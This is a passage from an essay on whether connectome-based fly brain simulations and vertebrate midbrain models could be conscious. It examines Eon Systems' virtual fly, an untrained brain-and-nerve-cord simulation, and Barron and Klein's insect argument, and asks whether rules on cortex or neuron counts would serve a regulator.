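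That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the announcement. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals about taste or dust to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that would normally send commands to the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement. They call the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

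*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain model. If the script made the body groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk, the video would look much the same. Some of Eon's supporters also objected. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

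Andregg went further in an interview carried by TechYes, saying that he and his colleagues think "this fly is conscious in a limited sense" and that it can smell, see and taste. But a system can respond to sugar without tasting anything, and Eon itself says that what the fly sees makes almost no difference to its behaviour. The demonstration provides very little evidence about whether the fly is conscious, because so much of the behaviour comes from the body's controllers.

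### How much the wiring can do without training

A later simulation gives better evidence of what a fly's wiring contributes. In the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the brain together with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They used Shiu's settings unchanged and put the network of 172,433 cells into a virtual body.

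The simulated flies walked through nine arenas with walls and reached 95% of the 32 odour sources. Shuffling which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, reduced this to 18%. Replaying the original leg commands with the senses switched off reduced it to 2%. A script that ignored the connectome could not have produced the drop from 95% to 18%.

Even here, code outside the network compares the odour on the fly's left and right to calculate which way to turn. The network determines how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards or away from the odour. Minnick and colleagues call this quantity "valence", a word philosophers use for how good or bad an experience feels. In the simulation, it is only the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance.

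Training can change the balance. All 20 flies reached the source of an odour before the researchers paired it with a signal that weakened certain synapses, and none did afterwards. But the signal had almost the same effect without the odour, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. They learned this connection only in a version where the researchers had cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

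The researchers' careful controls matter because a convincing walk proves little. They cite an experiment in which a worm's connectome, connected to a fly's body through a trained decoder, made the body walk like a fly.

### Barron and Klein's argument about insects

In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insect and vertebrate brains should be compared by what their parts do, not by whether they have the same parts. Insects have no cortex or vertebrate-type midbrain, so their anatomy seems to lack what every account in the earlier tables requires. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* sets out Barron and Klein's reasoning, which begins with Merker's claim that the midbrain can sustain experience without a cortex. They think it does this by combining information from the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings and using that model to guide action. They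 argue that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, does the same job, so insects should have experiences too if that job is what matters.

This is the reasoning behind Birch's position R5. Merker's own evidence came from vertebrates, so someone can accept his theory and still reject this extension of it.

One objection is that this description of the function is too general. A robot vacuum cleaner also combines signals from several sensors, tracks its position in a room and selects where to go next, and few people think that it feels anything. Barron and Klein could answer that the midbrain does this in a richer way, but they would then have to say which details matter and show that the central complex shares them. Merker's account also requires the mechanism to weigh the animal's needs, so a map and a steering system wouldn't be enough.

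We also can't check the conclusion directly. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, says that we have no empirical method for settling whether insects are conscious, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness needs particular structures. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep in insects. Much of this evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on Merker, but they accept that it can't provide certainty. *Phenomenal interface theory* adds that the hard bodies of invertebrates make signs of consciousness difficult to interpret, and that a list of such signs wouldn't explain how or why insects are conscious.

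The argument is weaker than Merker's because it needs his theory and an extra step. Suppose someone gives his theory a 20% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is, there is a 50% chance that the central complex performs the function the theory requires for consciousness. They should then give this argument for insect consciousness a 10% chance of being right. That is too high for a regulator who wants to be confident that a faithful fly model feels nothing.

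### Why a rule against cortex would miss the fly

A model of a fly's brain passes a rule against simulating a cortex, and it would also pass one against simulating a midbrain. Even a perfect copy would pass both, though under R5 it would contain everything that experience requires.

Present fly models are a long way from that. They include the central complex, but its neurons don't behave as they would in a living fly. When Minnick and colleagues activated each of 24 regions by itself, three parts of the central complex produced no response anywhere else. Most of their outgoing connections are inhibitory, and inhibition has no effect on neurons that are already silent. The central complex isn't completely inert, though, since one group of its steering neurons did influence the legs.

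The models also lack the needs that Merker's account requires. Shiu's model has no hunger, and Eon says its fly largely lacks internal state. The current models are therefore probably not conscious even on R5.

But this safety depends on simplifications that researchers want to correct. Minnick and colleagues propose adding electrical connections, background activity like that of a walking fly, and a reinforcement signal from the network's own neurons. Also adding hunger and letting the network itself choose between food and safety would remove most of the reasons for confidence. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* would then be more useful to the regulator than any list of vertebrate brain parts.

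### A vertebrate midbrain by itself

A rule against modelling cortex would also allow a model of only a vertebrate's midbrain, and the midbrain account applies to that model without a comparison between insects and vertebrates. The model would lack the hypothalamus, an important source of needs, so Merker might say it doesn't meet his conditions for consciousness. Panksepp would have more reason to worry, because it would still include the periaqueductal grey and its emotional circuits.

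To study how the midbrain makes choices, a modeller would have to replace the missing signals. A number representing hunger might be enough to complete Merker's mechanism. The midbrain may also need drive from the pons, since some patients fell into a coma after strokes that spared the midbrain, but a programmer can imitate that drive too. A faithful midbrain model with these additions would fail on both R4 and R5.

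| Model | Rule against cortex | R4: midbrain account, vertebrates only | R5: midbrain account, widened to insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 68 billion neurons | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Shiu's fly brain, 127,400 neurons | Passes | Passes | Probably passes, because of its simplifications |
| Faithful fly brain with a body and needs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Faithful vertebrate midbrain with substitute needs and drive | Passes | Fails | Fails |

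### What neuron counts can tell a regulator

The cerebellar simulation has more than 500,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly brain model, but it is the safer of the two if both become more faithful. A limit of one million neurons would prohibit the cerebellar simulation and allow the fly model.

Neuron counts are just as misleading within a single brain. The human cerebellum and cortex together contain about 99% of the brain's neurons, and the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the whole brainstem share the remaining 1%. A modeller could therefore leave out the cerebellum and cortex, and with them almost every neuron, and still keep everything Merker considers necessary for consciousness.

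A neuron count is more useful when a regulator compares it with the number in the original structure. Shiu's model includes more than nine-tenths of the fly brain's roughly 139,000 neurons, so hardly any part of the brain is missing, and any reassurance has to come from how the model's neurons work. A count can also help a regulator compare two models of the same region with equally realistic neurons, since the smaller one may contain too little of the circuit to do what the region does.

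The smallest models are reassuring for their size alone, since ten simulated neurons are too few to carry out any of the mechanisms these theorists describe. But none of their theories includes a threshold between ten neurons and a fly's brain at which doubt should begin. The OpenWorm project simulates a nematode worm with 302 neurons, which falls in that range.

Neuron counts do predict who can build a model. The cerebellar simulation needed a national supercomputer, so a regulator could easily find out about it. Hobbyists can work with fly models. A male fly's connectome was released in 2026, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and people then connected it to video games such as Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most had no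 working loop from the senses to movement. He also says flatly that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. That is probably true of these projects, but a better model could spread just as quickly.

Small models are also easy to copy. If simulating a fly neuron took about as much computing power as simulating a neuron in the human cerebellum, a computer that could run one human cerebellum could instead run half a million fly brains. A regulator who knew only the total number of neurons couldn't tell which one was running.
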